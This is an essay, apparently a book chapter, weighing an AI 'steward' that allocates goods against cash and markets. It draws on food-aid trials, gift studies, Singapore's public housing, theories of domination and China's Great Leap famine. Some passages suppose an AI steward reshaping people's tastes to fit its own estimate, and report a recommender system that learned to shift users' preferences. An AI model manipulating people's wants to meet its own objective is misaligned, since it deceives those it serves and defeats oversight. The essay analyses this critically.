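Suppose a household would split 100 in cash evenly between food and everything else, both priced at 1 a unit, but the government gives it 70 units of food and 30 of everything else. Economists often describe such tastes with a Cobb-Douglas function, which here makes the household's utility the square root of the product of the two amounts. With 100 in cash, the household would buy 50 of each and reach a utility of 50. The parcel gives it √(70 × 30), or about 45.8. The household could reach that level by spending 45.8 on each good, so a parcel that cost 100 is worth about 92 in cash to it. Economists call this loss of about 8 a deadweight loss, because it is spending that benefits nobody.

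The loss grows quickly as the household's tastes move away from the packer's. For households with other tastes, the weights in the formula change, and the same parcel has these values:

| Share of its money the household would spend on food | Cash value to it of the 70/30 parcel |
|---|---|
| 70% | 100 |
| 50% | 92 |
| 30% | 71 |
| 10% | 45 |

A standard parcel can therefore serve unusual households badly even if it suits typical ones perfectly. But small mismatches do little harm. A household that wanted 50 units of food and got 55 would be only about half of one per cent worse off.

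The loss disappears if the household can swap its surplus food at full price, because it then ends up with 50 of each. The parcel is also as good as cash if the household already buys more food than the parcel contains, because it can then spend less of its own money on food.

### Ten foods in 208 villages

In the early 2000s the Mexican government began giving poor rural households a monthly box of food under a programme called PAL. Nutritionists chose the contents, which included beans, rice, oil, corn flour and powdered milk with added iron and zinc. The government randomly assigned 208 villages in eight southern states to four groups. Two groups got the box, and one of them was meant to get nutrition classes as well, though in practice both attended some. A third got 150 pesos a month in cash, and the fourth got nothing. *Testing Paternalism* (Cunha, 2012) compared surveys of about 33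 households in each village from before the programme and about two years later.

The government set the cash at 150 pesos because it paid about that much wholesale for the box of food. The same food cost about 205 pesos at local prices, so Cunha scaled up the effect of the cash to compare transfers of equal value.

| Rise in monthly consumption per person, compared with villages that got nothing (pesos) | Food box | Cash of equal value |
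|---|---|---|
| All food | 49.6 | 45.6 |
| The ten foods in the box | 48.8 | 11.7 |
| Powdered milk | 25.2 | 4.9 |
| Fruit and vegetables | 9.6 | 18.1 |
| Junk food and sweet drinks | about 2 | about 2 |

Total food consumption rose by about the same amount whether households got cash or the box, as the theory predicts, because nearly every household with cash spent more than 205 pesos on food. The box mostly changed which foods people ate. About 82 per cent of the households that got cash consumed no powdered milk, while those that got the box consumed it and cut back on liquid milk. Cunha estimates that about 28 per cent of the value of the box was food that households would not have eaten if given cash.

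Officials often fear that poor people will spend cash on drink and cigarettes. Cunha found no significant rise in spending on either. He warns that the women who usually answered the survey may not have known about all the alcohol their families bought. But the households had spent so much on other things that little of the transfer was left for alcohol.

The case for the box rests on children's health. The share of children getting the recommended amount of iron was 11 percentage points higher with the box than with cash, and for zinc it was 9 points higher. Children in the box villages also grew about 0.7 centimetres more, a difference just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance. There was no clear difference in weight, sickness or anaemia after about a year of aid. The box was also worth more than the cash, which tilts these comparisons in its favour. The nutritionists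 changed what children ate without making them measurably much healthier, although the benefits may take more than a year to show.

Cunha also reports that delivering each box to the villages cost about 30 pesos, or 20 per cent of its wholesale price, while a similar Mexican programme spent 2.4 per cent on delivering cash. But the government bought food more cheaply than villagers could. It spent about 180 pesos on each box, including delivery, and the same sum would have delivered about 176 pesos in cash. The box was therefore better value for any household that thought it worth more than 86 per cent of its local price. These figures leave out the cost of warehouses and packing staff, which Cunha could not measure. The saving came from buying wholesale, not from who chose the foods, so a steward could keep it by giving people money and selling them food at cost.

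Food boxes can also help people who never receive one. In *The Price Effects of Cash Versus In-Kind Transfers* (2017), Cunha, De Giorgi and Jayachandran found significantly lower prices in villages that got boxes than in those that got cash, because lorries had brought in extra food. That is a good reason to send goods to a remote village with few shops, even if poor people choose well.

### Rice and eggs in Indonesia

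Some other trials have had different results from the Mexican one. *The Impact of Cash and Food Transfers* (2015), a study of a trial in Niger, notes that food aid in Sri Lanka raised total food spending less than cash did, although theory predicts no difference when households already eat more than the aid provides, as they did there. In Niger, food improved diets more than cash did, while households given cash spent more on home repairs and farming.

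The largest test compared rice with food vouchers, which fall between goods and cash. Indonesia had long distributed subsidised rice through village officials, who commonly shared it among more families than the government intended. The government then began replacing the rice with electronic vouchers, which families could exchange for rice or eggs at private shops, and randomised the change across 105 districts. *Electronic Food Vouchers* (Banerjee, Hanna and colleagues, 2023) found that the intended households received 46 per cent more help in the voucher districts. Poverty fell by 20 per cent among households that had been in the poorest 15 per cent.

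Most of this gain came from getting the aid to the right families, which a competent steward would do with or without vouchers. Families in the voucher districts also got better rice and could take some of their aid as eggs. But cash offers far more choice than two foods do, so the trial is better evidence about officials diverting rice than about consumer sovereignty.

### Grandparents and friends

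The givers in these trials were strangers to the people they helped, and a steward would know its people much better. Joel Waldfogel, then an economist at Yale, collected data on how much that helps. For *The Deadweight Loss of Christmas* (1993), he asked students what their holiday presents had cost and what they were worth to them, leaving out sentimental value. In his first survey, 86 students estimated that their presents had cost $438 on average but would have paid only $313 for them. In the second, 58 students said how much cash would be as good as each present, and for presents other than cash their answers averaged about 84 per cent of the price.

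The loss depended on the giver. Recipients valued presents from grandparents at 63 per cent of their price, those from aunts and uncles at 64 per cent, and those from parents and siblings at about 86 per cent. The figure for friends was 99 per cent, though it rests on 31 presents and could easily be off by 15 points. Grandparents seemed to recognise the problem, because 42 per cent of their gifts were cash or gift certificates, compared with 6 per cent of friends' gifts.

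The students came from rich families and had to guess the prices, so the exact percentages matter less than the ranking. In *Does Consumer Irrationality Trump Consumer Sovereignty?*, Waldfogel (2004) later compared presents with things people had bought for themselves, and found that their own purchases gave them between 10 and 18 per cent more value per dollar.

These results count less against a steward than they seem to. In Waldfogel's theory, a giver can't do better than cash if the recipient knows about all the goods on offer. If she doesn't, a giver who knows her tastes may find something she values above its price but would never have picked herself. A steward that knew her tastes could do this every day. By the same reasoning, a steward unsure of her tastes should give cash, as grandparents often do. Cash also makes her less dependent on whoever supplies the goods, as Alaska's dividend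 shows on a larger scale.

### When to overrule people

Defenders of modeled welfare can point to choices that people themselves regret. The economists Jonathan Gruber and Sendhil Mullainathan found that people likely to smoke reported being happier where cigarette taxes were higher. If a tax can help smokers, a steward that stopped supplying cigarettes might help them more. But smokers can also commit themselves in advance to quitting. In a trial in the Philippines, Xavier Giné, Dean Karlan and Jonathan Zinman offered smokers a savings account whose balance they would forfeit if they failed a nicotine test six months later. Only 11 per cent accepted, but the smokers who received the offer were 3 percentage points more likely than others to pass a surprise test after a year. A steward could offer such contracts for anything people struggle to resist. They would not help an addict who does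 not want to stop, and I think the case for overruling someone's choice is strongest there.

People also choose badly when they lack information. A mother who has never bought powdered milk may not know that some brands contain iron. The steward can tell her, or send her a free tin, without deciding for her. O'Neill, Vrizzi and colleagues (2026), in *The economic alignment problem of artificial intelligence*, want AI policy to favour tools that add to people's autonomy over systems that act by themselves. Such advice would fit that preference. Advice isn't always enough, since nobody has time to study the evidence on every medicine, and most people are glad that a regulator keeps the dangerous ones off the shelves.

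Adaptive preferences are harder to deal with. The philosopher Jon Elster used the term for wants that people have trimmed to fit what they can get, like the fox in the fable who decides that the grapes he cannot reach are sour. The economist Amartya Sen often cited a health survey near Calcutta in 1944, the year after the Bengal famine began. Nearly half the widowers described their health as bad or indifferent, but only 2.5 per cent of the widows did, although the widows were probably in worse health. A steward that gave those women only the care they asked for would probably have given them too little.

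But a steward could use the same diagnosis to dismiss any want it found puzzling. A nun who is content with a bare room may have trained herself out of wanting more, and she may also be right about what matters to her. Her purchases would look the same in either case. The steward could offer her more and see whether she took it. Free clinics and some patient explanation would probably have brought in many of the widows. Offering people more options solves much of the problem and lets the nun keep living as she does.

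### Sugden's defence of opportunity

The British economist Robert Sugden rejects the idea that planners should look for people's true preferences. Psychologists have shown that choices depend on things that shouldn't matter, such as which dish comes first in a canteen. Many economists respond by asking what a person would choose if she were fully informed and made no mistakes, and then steering her towards that choice. In *The Community of Advantage* (2018), Sugden argues that they have imagined a perfectly rational person trapped inside the ordinary one. Psychology gives us no reason to think she exists. If she doesn't exist, no amount of data will help the steward find out what she wants.

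Sugden thinks people have an interest in opportunity, meaning the chance to get whatever they turn out to want and are willing to pay for, even if their wants are inconsistent. A woman who buys a cake on Tuesday and regrets it on Wednesday has no grounds for complaint against the baker, but she would if he had refused to serve her for her own good. This argument doesn't depend on the planner being ignorant or selfish, so it applies to an AI as much as to an official.

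Some people find choosing a burden and might prefer a food parcel to cash. Sugden's scheme allows this, because anyone with money can pay the steward to choose for them and stop when they like. Someone who receives only parcels can't switch to choosing for themselves. Sugden's view is weaker on addiction, where one purchase can destroy many later opportunities, and it offers little guidance on children.

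In *On Liberty*, Mill gives another, simpler reason to let people choose. He says a man's own way of laying out his existence is best "because it is his own mode". If a steward chose a man's home, books and musical instrument well, the man might have a very good life and still feel that he had done little to make it. This argument matters most for where and with whom we live, what we believe and how we spend our days. It matters less for choices like an electricity tariff, through which few people express themselves and which most would gladly leave to a machine.

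### Predicting what people would choose

A steward might try to satisfy both sides by predicting what each person would choose and then delivering it. Joon Sung Park and colleagues made an early attempt at such prediction in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans for two hours each. The researchers gave each transcript to a language model and told it to answer questions as that person would.

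On a standard social survey, the simulated people matched the real people's answers about 69 per cent of the time. The real people matched their own answers from two weeks earlier only 81 per cent of the time, so the researchers reported that the simulations were 85 per cent as accurate as the people themselves. Simulations that knew only a person's age, sex, race and political views scored 71 per cent on the same scale. The interviews helped less in predicting choices in economic games, such as how much money to share with a stranger.

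In 2025 a Columbia University team that included the marketing scholar Olivier Toubia tested the idea on less familiar questions. The team built "digital twins" of about 2,000 Americans from more than 500 answers each, then ran 19 new studies on both the people and their twins. The correlation between a twin's answers and its person's averaged about 0.2, where 1 would be a perfect match. The twins did only slightly better than a language model given no information about the individual, and their answers varied less than real people's.

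These numbers are a weak basis for a case against a steward, because AI has improved a great deal since and a steward would have decades of purchases to learn from. In the simple model of the parcel, small errors would also do almost no harm. But in many choices there is no amount to get slightly wrong. If a steward sends a woman to a town that resembles the one she would have chosen, her friends may still be in the other one. The lack of variety in the twins' answers is a more specific worry, because a predictor that pulls everybody towards the average makes its largest mistakes with unusual people, who also lost most from the standard parcel.

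The steward would also need to check its predictions. If it delivers boots without asking, it never learns that the recipient would have bought sandals. It could find out by accepting returns at full value, but a parcel that people can always return for its full price is nearly the same as cash.

### Wants that the steward has made

In the worked example, the household loses 8 because it wants 50 of food and gets 70. The steward can remove this loss by sending less food, or by leaving the parcel unchanged and teaching the household to like food more. Once the household wants a 70/30 split, the formula values the parcel at 100 and the loss disappears. If the steward aims at satisfaction as measured by its own model, either method counts as success, and the second may be cheaper.

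The steward could shape people's tastes without intending to, because people get used to what they are given. After 1945, Japanese schools served lunches made with American flour and powdered milk, which probably helped a generation get used to bread. A steward that supplied everything would have this effect on every taste, and its data would then show people asking for what it happened to supply.

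Markets shape wants too. In *The Affluent Society* (1958), the economist John Kenneth Galbraith argued that wants created by advertising can't justify the production that satisfies them. Hayek replied in 1961 that we learn almost every want beyond the most basic from the people around us, and that our love of music or novels is no less important because we learned it that way. He added that each producer can try to influence consumers, but no single producer decides what they want. His reply works against Galbraith, but it fails under a steward that runs the only studio, shop and school.

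In *Post-AGI Economies*, Perrier (2026) works out how this affects the First Welfare Theorem, the standard result that competitive markets are efficient. In the theorem's proof, if someone would prefer a different bundle of goods, that bundle must cost more than she can spend, or she would have bought it. At market prices, an allocation that was better for some people and worse for nobody would therefore cost more than everything the economy can produce. The proof takes people's preferences as given before trade begins.

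Perrier extends the model so that a person's welfare depends on her goods, on rights that protect her autonomy, and on the institutions around her. The model also allows an AI that chooses for her to have an objective that differs from her welfare. The old proof still works if prices or rules cover every one of these factors that matters to her. One condition is that nobody can manipulate how another person forms her preferences unless the manipulator has to compensate her or a public rule governs the manipulation. If the conditions fail, goods can still be cheap and every market can still clear, but the proof no longer shows that the result is efficient, though it might be by luck.

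The theorem depends mostly on its conditions, which require somebody to have priced or regulated everything that might go wrong. It is about competitive markets in which nobody controls prices, so it does not apply directly to a steward. It compares allocations under one fixed set of institutions and can't be used to decide whether to have a steward at all. The condition about manipulation does carry over. In a market, a government could in principle enforce it against a firm, but a steward would have to enforce it against itself.

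Perrier's treatment of delegates applies more directly. Suppose an AI picks the bundle it thinks best for a woman, and its estimate of her welfare is never wrong by more than 3 points for any bundle. Its pick is then at most 6 points worse than her best one, because it can overrate its own pick by 3 and underrate the best by 3. Better estimates reduce this possible loss, which is reassuring only if the steward has the right aim, unlike the planners of China's Great Leap. Even then, the steward could reduce the error by changing her to fit its estimate instead of correcting the estimate.

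One remedy is to judge the steward by what people would have wanted without its influence. Micah Carroll and colleagues tried something similar in 2022 with simulated recommender systems, the programs that choose which videos or posts to show. A system trained to keep users engaged over the long run learned to change their tastes, and the researchers reduced the effect by penalising shifts beyond those they considered safe. For a whole society, somebody would have to say how tastes would have changed naturally. The Mexican experiment could measure the effect of the food box because some villages received nothing. To make a similar comparison, a steward's auditors would need communities that had their own schools and media and were free to want things the steward thought bad for them.

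## Public housing in Singapore and the competent provider

The planners in most of the earlier cases either planned badly or used their position against their enemies. Singapore's Housing and Development Board (HDB), the state agency that builds and sells most of the country's homes, resembles the steward much more closely. It allocates only one essential good, but it does so competently, and voters have returned the party that created it at every general election since.

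When the People's Action Party (PAP) set up the board in 1960, many Singaporeans lived in slums and crowded settlements, and only 9 per cent lived in public housing. *Estimating Ethnic Preferences Using Ethnic Housing Quotas in Singapore* (Wong, 2012) reports that the share later reached 82 per cent. SmartWealth's *13+ Housing & Household Statistics in Singapore (2026)* puts it now at 77.2 per cent, and the home ownership rate at 91.2 per cent. The sociologist Chua Beng Huat counts Singaporeans among the best-housed people in the world. He attributes this partly to the state's ownership of about 90 per cent of the land, much of which it took from private landlords in the 1960s and 1970s. Buyers pay for a 99-year lease out of compulsory savings accounts, and the flat goes back to the state when the lease ends.

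Households apply for new flats before the board builds them. A computer ballot gives each household a place in the queue, and it then waits about three or four years for the keys. In the November 2026 sale, families earning up to S$16,000 a month and single people earning up to S$8,000 could apply, according to The Straits Times' *7,964 BTO flats launched as higher income ceilings take effect* (2026). A four-room flat cost between S$312,000 in the north of the island and S$832,000 near the centre, before grants. Buyers of the best-placed flats must stay ten years and repay up to 11 per cent of the price when they sell. After the minimum stay, owners can sell on a resale market, though the board must approve each sale.

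A steward could use prices, lotteries and published rules to avoid judging people one by one. Singapore's public housing provider uses all three, and its example shows how much individual judgment remains.

### Who counts as a household

When Wong wrote, people applying to the board for a new flat had to be married and at least 21. Single people could buy resale flats from the 1990s, but only from age 35. In the 2010s the board began selling them new two-room flats in the less central estates, and since 2024 it has done so across the island. A 29-year-old who does not want to marry can live with her parents, rent, or pay private prices. Singaporeans joke that asking someone to apply for a flat is the real proposal, and couples often apply early to shorten the wait.

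Waiting until 35 does not guarantee a flat either. In June 2026 some projects with two-room flats drew as many as 19.3 applications per flat, according to *Why are singles' BTO application rates still so high?* (Liew, 2026). Someone who applied three times a year for five years at those odds would have about a 45 per cent chance of never getting a flat. Most projects draw fewer applications per flat, and the board plans to build nearly 50 per cent more two-room flats between 2026 and 2028. In July 2026 the housing minister, Chee Hong Tat, said that social norms had changed and that the government might lower the age limit. *Govt considering lowering singles' eligible age to buy HDB flats* (MustShareNews, 2026) reports that he also promised to keep encouraging marriage.

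The board can also tighten its definition of a household. Since 1993 it has let families combine two small adjoining flats into one. Single people could buy these "jumbo" flats on the resale market until a seller asked S$2.18 million for one in 2026 and the public complained. Under the new rules, only households with at least five family members may buy a newly converted flat of 114 square metres or more, according to CNA's *New family size requirements for buying, converting new jumbo flats*. Chee's reason was that each converted flat uses up one that another household could have had. The rule clearly favours a family of five over five friends, but it will free very little space, because a family of five also uses up the extra flat and only about 40 jumbo flats change hands in a year.

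### The ethnic quotas

Singapore had racial riots in the 1960s, and by the late 1980s the government worried that ethnic groups were clustering in particular estates. In March 1989 it capped the share of Chinese, Malays and Indians in every block and neighbourhood. The neighbourhood caps are 2 to 8 percentage points above each group's share of the population in 2000, and the block caps are 3 points above the neighbourhood caps. Nobody had to move out, but the caps restrict resale. Once a block reaches its Chinese limit, for example, only Chinese owners there may sell to Chinese buyers. A Malay owner then loses the largest group of possible buyers, since about 77 per cent of the population is Chinese.

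Wong, an economist, used the quotas to estimate how much people care about their neighbours' ethnicity. She matched more than 500,000 names in the phone book to ethnic groups and combined them with a year of resale prices from 2005 and 2006. Without quotas, sellers would take the highest bid and everyone would face the same price. But prices jumped near the quota limits, and buyers from different groups paid different amounts for the same location. Those differences helped her separate, for example, a preference for Chinese neighbours from a preference for the shops and schools in a Chinese area. All three ethnic groups wanted some neighbours of their own ethnicity, but past a certain point they preferred new neighbours from other groups.

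These preferences give the planner a respectable reason to step in. Each family that moves changes the mix for everyone else, so a city can become segregated even if most people would like it mixed, and a quota can preserve the mix. Wong calculated the mix that would best serve people's estimated preferences and found that only about a third of neighbourhoods were close to it, within 7 percentage points for Chinese and Malays and 3 for Indians. This result doesn't show whether neighbourhoods would be closer to the best mix without quotas, and it leaves out racial peace, the government's main reason for the quotas.

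A better-informed steward could set a different ethnic cap for every street and probably satisfy more people. It would still have to decide how much Malay owners should lose for the sake of social peace, and whether to let people live only among their own ethnic group if they want to.

### Upgrading and the vote

The board renovates older estates, which makes them more pleasant and raises the value of the flats. On 31 December 1996, two days before a general election, Prime Minister Goh Chok Tong told residents of a newly renovated estate how the government would decide which estates came next: "The stronger your support, the further ahead you will be in the queue." In *Speech by Prime Minister Goh Chok Tong at the Completion Ceremony* (Goh, 1996), he explained that builders could not renovate every estate at once, so some had to wait. He credited the budget surpluses that funded the work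 to PAP policies, and said people who enjoyed the surpluses while voting against the party were "free riding". He added that good government would last only if people had an incentive to vote for it.

Goh denied that he was threatening anyone, saying that the PAP was offering a programme and that voters who chose another party had turned it down. Philosophers often separate threats from offers by asking whether a person who refuses ends up worse off than she would normally have been. Goh's promise that every constituency would eventually get upgrading set that baseline. Moving a block back in the queue because of its votes left its residents worse off than he had promised, so they had reason to see it as a threat. Threats and offers would be even harder to tell apart under a steward that was the sole provider of everything, because the steward would decide what people normally get.

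The PAP won 81 of the 83 seats in the 1997 election. The Independent reported that the opposition's vote fell to about a third, from 39 per cent in 1991. Two of the four constituencies that had elected opposition members in 1991 went back to the PAP, but Potong Pasir and Hougang re-elected theirs. Goh had warned opposition estates that they would become slums. Upgrading was only one possible cause of the result, since the party also had friendly newspapers, redrawn constituencies and a divided opposition.

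The link between votes and upgrading weakened slowly. In October 2009 the government chose blocks in both constituencies for new lifts, though the law professor Eugene Tan told reporters that it was still trading upgrading for votes, but more subtly (SMU, 2009). The opposition won a five-member constituency, Aljunied, in 2011, and Chua notes that nobody has repeated the threat at an election since. The government may have changed its speeches more than its behaviour. In *The political economy of public housing upgrading programs*, Diao, Sing and Zhang (2024) matched records of upgrading, flat sales and constituency boundaries from 2010 to 2016. They found that upgrading in PAP constituencies rose significantly one quarter before general elections. When a block was chosen, nearby blocks became less likely to be next and their prices fell. The fall was 1.9 percentage points larger in opposition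 areas, or S$9,500 on a flat worth S$500,000.

Opposition areas do get upgraded now. In May 2026 the government added a group of blocks in Aljunied, with up to 1,697 households, to a national programme that has renovated about 409,000 flats since 2007. The Online Citizen's *Pritam Singh welcomes Eunos HDB flats upgrade benefiting 1,697 households* (2026) quotes the area's opposition MP, Pritam Singh, thanking the ministry. When he took over in 2011, the ward had well over 100 blocks and the programme had reached none of them. Only two are still waiting. The PAP had held the ward until 2011, so the earlier delay is unlikely to have been a punishment for voting against it.

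Residents also vote on the work itself, which goes ahead only if 75 per cent of a block's citizen households agree. But HDB's rules put the local committee for each project under the "adviser" to the government's grassroots organisations. In opposition areas, the adviser is usually a PAP politician and not the elected MP.

### The kindly master

The Irish philosopher Philip Pettit, the best-known modern defender of republican freedom, would object to the upgrading queue even if no minister had mentioned it in a speech. On his definition, one person dominates another to the extent that he can interfere "with impunity and at will" in choices the other is in a position to make. Having every option open doesn't make someone free if another person can close those options whenever he likes. Pettit's example is a slave whose master is kind and never interferes. The master could start tomorrow, so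 everything the slave does, he does by the master's leave. The slave will probably flatter the master and hide his own opinions. Even if he does neither, he is still a slave, and Pettit thinks any account of freedom that calls him free is wrong.

That argument implies that a housing provider's power matters more than any threat to use it. The government could have linked upgrading to votes before it did, so a flat owner in Hougang already depended on its choosing not to. The master's kindness doesn't remove this dependence, because the kindness also depends on his will. The argument doesn't assume that the master is cruel or incompetent, so it applies fully to a benevolent AI.

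Interference is not always domination, however. Pettit describes an alcoholic who is grateful to the friend who locks up his drinks. If the alcoholic gave the friend the key and can ask for it back, the friend is acting on his instructions. Pettit thinks a state can have a similar relationship with citizens who control it, so a republican could accept a powerful steward that answered to the people it served.

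### What unused power takes away

Liberals such as Ian Carter and Matthew Kramer reply that unused power does not by itself take away freedom. On their view, a person's freedom depends on which combinations of actions other people would prevent. A slave who has to flatter his master can speak his mind or go unpunished, but not both, so ordinary negative liberty already explains why he is unfree. It also explains what was wrong with Goh's queue, because a resident could not both vote for the opposition and stay near the front.

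Kramer then imagines a gentle giant who is stronger and cleverer than all his neighbours. He could rule them, but he dislikes the idea and lives quietly in the hills. They don't flatter him, because they don't need to, and Kramer thinks it makes no sense to call them unfree. The giant's strength doesn't reduce their freedom if he is certain to leave them alone, but if he is only likely to, they lose a little freedom, in proportion to the chance that he changes his mind.

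A perfectly benevolent steward is rather like the giant, except that the giant's neighbours grow their own food rather than depending on him. If the steward would never punish criticism, people could criticise it and keep their homes, and every other combination of options would be open to them too. A republican who still objects must say what they lack, and the most plausible answer is standing. An adult whose rich father pays her rent, and certainly always will, may reasonably mind that her home is a gift. But it is debatable whether she minds a loss of freedom or a loss of equality, and the liberal can agree that equality matters.

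The philosopher Thomas Simpson also objects that any check on a ruler consists of people, and enough of them acting together could oppress everyone else. If the mere ability to interfere destroys freedom, then nobody has ever been free or can be. Pettit answers that a crowd that has not organised itself is not yet an agent with a will that anyone could be subject to. This answer leaves his objection to a steward intact, since a steward is already a single organised agent. It works less well for the people who would have to restrain the steward, because they must organise to do it.

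In practice the two sides are closer than this suggests. Nobody can be certain that a steward will show restraint for a century, so Carter and Kramer also have a reason to want checks, and that reason grows stronger as dependence on the steward grows. The two sides would disagree only if the steward's good behaviour were guaranteed, in which case republicans would still insist on checks and liberals would see no need for them.

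### Turning discretion into something people can check

The most common defence of arrangements like Singapore's is that the provider's power is checked. The board publishes its rules, courts can review official decisions, and voters can remove the government.

Elections have worked in this way without a change of government. In 1981 the port authority needed the land under its workers' housing in a constituency called Anson, and the ministry refused to give the families priority for new flats. They voted for the opposition at a by-election, which ended the PAP's monopoly of parliamentary seats, and the prime minister promptly promised them homes. After the price of flats contributed to the PAP's loss of seats in 2011, a new minister quickly introduced measures to make them more affordable. Chua concludes that dependence on the board also gives citizens leverage over the government. Critics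 think this leverage is weaker than it should be. The Singaporean magazine Jom, in *And you may find yourself living in a shotgun shack*, finds the evidence that the government manipulates constituency boundaries overwhelming. Many voters, though, seem to support the PAP simply because they think it governs well.

Courts can sometimes limit a government's discretion. In March 2012 Vellama Marie Muthu, a cleaner who lived in Hougang, asked the courts whether the prime minister could delay a by-election there for as long as he liked. The by-election took place that May, and she lost her case because the seat was no longer vacant. But the Court of Appeal held in 2013 that a prime minister must call a by-election within a reasonable time.

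Published rules bind the provider less than they seem to. From 2022, people who had owned private homes had to wait 15 months before buying certain resale flats. By March 2025 the board had received about 5,500 appeals for exemption and allowed roughly a quarter, according to Berita Harian's *Tempoh tunggu 15 bulan pemilik rumah privet beli flat HDB dimansuh* (2026). Those exceptions were probably humane, but each was also an official's decision about a particular household. Rules can also change quickly, as when new conditions for jumbo flats came a few months after the complaints. The board protected existing owners by letting them sell under the old rules, but it chose to do so.

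*Digital Domination* (Hamilton, 2025) applies Pettit's idea to AI, mainly to the algorithms that choose what people see on social media. Hamilton argues that these algorithms and the companies behind them dominate users who cannot hold them to account, even when the algorithms do no harm. He also discusses the opposing argument by Jacob Sparks and Athmeya Jayaram that rule by algorithm could reduce domination. In their view, an algorithm has no will, so nobody is subject to one. It applies a rule without an official's discretion, and it doesn't get tired, hungry or proud.

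This account fits Singapore's ballot very well, because applicants don't have to flatter anyone to get a good random number. It fits a steward badly, because an AI that works out what "the good of the people" requires, and revises its plans when circumstances change, exercises at least as much discretion as a minister. If it has no will of its own, then the people who chose its aims rule through it. Sparks and Jayaram partly concede this. They say a bank's lending algorithm may just carry out its makers' wishes unless the bank has officials who are subject to citizens' influence. They want the people's representatives to introduce such systems, and citizens to be able to appeal to a person or to another automated system. Hamilton would add explanations for each decision, more power for users to override it, and institutions that reach across borders.

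A steward could meet some of these demands better than any ministry. It could publish its allocation rule as a program, so that anyone refused a flat could run it on their own file and check the decision. It could also release anonymised records, provided nobody could be identified from them, so that outside researchers could look for favouritism, as Diao and colleagues did. Appeals would be harder, because a second AI trained in the same way might repeat the first one's mistake, and a human judge would need a home and an income that the steward didn't control.

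Elections would need the most redesign. They influenced the PAP because its politicians wanted to keep their seats, and an AI without ambition would have no such incentive. A benevolent steward would treat an angry vote as information, but it might conclude that the voters were wrong. The vote would therefore have to change something directly, for example by giving an elected assembly the sole power to change the allocation rule, with a year's notice before any change took effect. This is a reason for somebody to hold that power, but it doesn't settle who has the right to it.

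### No neutral definition of need

Even a steward under perfect control would have to decide what people need. Suppose it has 300 square metres of living space to divide among a family of five, two friends who hold prayer meetings at home, and a sculptor who lives alone. It could follow any of three reasonable rules.

| Rule for sharing 300 square metres | Family of five | Two friends | Sculptor |
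|---|---|---|---|
| Equal space per person | 188 | 75 | 38 |
| Equal space per home | 100 | 100 | 100 |
| In proportion to the square root of household size | 144 | 91 | 65 |

Economists often divide income by the square root of household size when they compare households, because people who live together share a kitchen and a bathroom. All three allocations are efficient, so efficiency is not a reason to prefer one over another. Equal space per person makes large families comfortable but sculpture nearly impossible. The other rules give the sculptor more space and the family less.

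Liberal philosophers such as John Rawls distinguish neutrality of aim from neutrality of effect. A government is neutral in its aims if it does not choose rules in order to promote one way of life. It is neutral in its effects if its rules make no way of life easier or harder than another, which Rawls thought impossible. Singapore's marriage rule is not neutral in either sense, and the government says openly that it favours families. A steward could avoid favouring families, but two of the rules in the table would still discourage sculpture, even though none of the rules aims to.

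Some of the biases in Singapore's housing policy look unintended. The board puts most of its subsidy into flats that people buy, and rents small ones to the poorest 5 or 6 per cent of households. Owners of larger flats have made big profits on resale, as Chua points out, while people who move often or dislike owning property miss out on most of these benefits. The flats also replaced the *kampong*, the old villages, and because the state owns nearly all the land, there is nowhere to build another. In *Public Housing in Singapore*, Gee and Lim (2024) ask Singaporeans to debate the costs of putting one national goal, or one group of citizens, ahead of the rest. A debate would make such costs public, but any policy would still have some.

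Giving people money avoids much of this, because the sculptor can spend less on food and more on space. But the steward still has to decide whether a newborn gets the same allowance as an adult, and large families do better if so. Some ways of life also depend on what the neighbours do. An observant Jew may want a street that is quiet on Saturdays, and a Tamil speaker may want to hear Tamil on the stairs. No allowance can buy either of these unless enough people who want the same thing can settle together, which Singapore's quotas limit.

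The objection applies to any allocator, even one with no prejudices and perfect information. It applies to markets too, which favour people whose tastes are cheap or whose skills are in demand. But a market doesn't impose one definition on everyone, and the sculptor may find an old warehouse that nobody else wants. The steward could copy this with communities like Nozick's, each choosing its own rule for sharing space. The sculptor would still need a community that counted homes and had room for her, and the steward would first have had to decide how much space each community got.

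## China's Great Leap and the village experiments that followed

If communities could each choose a rule for sharing space, everyone could see how the different rules worked, and a community with a bad rule could copy its neighbours. From 1958 to 1961 China's government ran farming for a country of about 650 million people under a single plan, which failed across most of the country at once. Twenty years later a few villages broke the government's farming rules, and within five years nearly all the others had copied them.

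### A record harvest on paper

In November 1957 the Chinese leader Mao Zedong declared that China would overtake Britain within fifteen years. The campaign he launched the next year, the Great Leap Forward, merged farms into huge communes and moved workers into industry. According to *Information Distortion in Hierarchical Organizations*, a preliminary draft by Fan, Xiong and Zhou (2016), Mao first made senior colleagues such as Zhou Enlai confess to excessive caution, and several local leaders who doubted the campaign lost their posts. About 41 million people, a fifth of the farm workforce, left farming between 1957 and 1958.

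Officials then competed to report enormous harvests. In June 1958 a commune in Henan province claimed a wheat yield of about 15 tonnes a hectare. By September officials in Guangdong were claiming about 450 tonnes of rice a hectare, when Chinese rice farmers today harvest about 7. Fan and colleagues list 22 provinces that overstated their 1958 harvest, by amounts ranging from 13 per cent in Jilin to 308 per cent in Shandong. The leaders in Beijing discounted these reports, but by far too little. The vice-premier in charge of agriculture guaranteed at least 375 million tonnes of grain, but the true harvest was about 200 million. Mao worried about having too much grain and proposed sowing less, so in 1959 farmers sowed about a tenth less land.

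That year's harvest fell by 15 per cent, but the government took more grain from the countryside than the year before and exported a record 4.16 million tonnes. Meng, Qian and Yared (2015) explain in *The Institutional Causes of China's Great Famine, 1959-1961* why peasants had no other source of food. The government had banned private grain stores and private markets, fed people in communal kitchens, and stopped them from moving elsewhere. When a kitchen ran out of grain, the people who ate there starved. In *The Great Leap Forward*, Li and Yang attribute 61 per cent of the fall in output to government policy, though the official explanation was bad weather.

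The exact death toll is unknown, and Meng and colleagues give published estimates ranging from 16.5 million to 45 million. The highest comes from the historian Frank Dikötter, who worked from party archives. ChinaFile's *Who Killed More* treats his figure and the Chinese journalist Yang Jisheng's 35 million as the most credible. The political scientist James C. Scott, reviewing Yang's *Tombstone* in the London Review of Books, noted that Dikötter's total is about 10 million above most experts' estimates but did not think it preposterous.

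### Quotas fixed before the harvest

Meng and colleagues calculate that after the government took its share of the 1959 harvest, the countryside still had about 2,330 calories a day for each rural person, nearly three times what they think people needed to stay alive. So the food must have been very unevenly distributed. They also found that death rates were higher in provinces that grew more grain per head, but only in the famine years.

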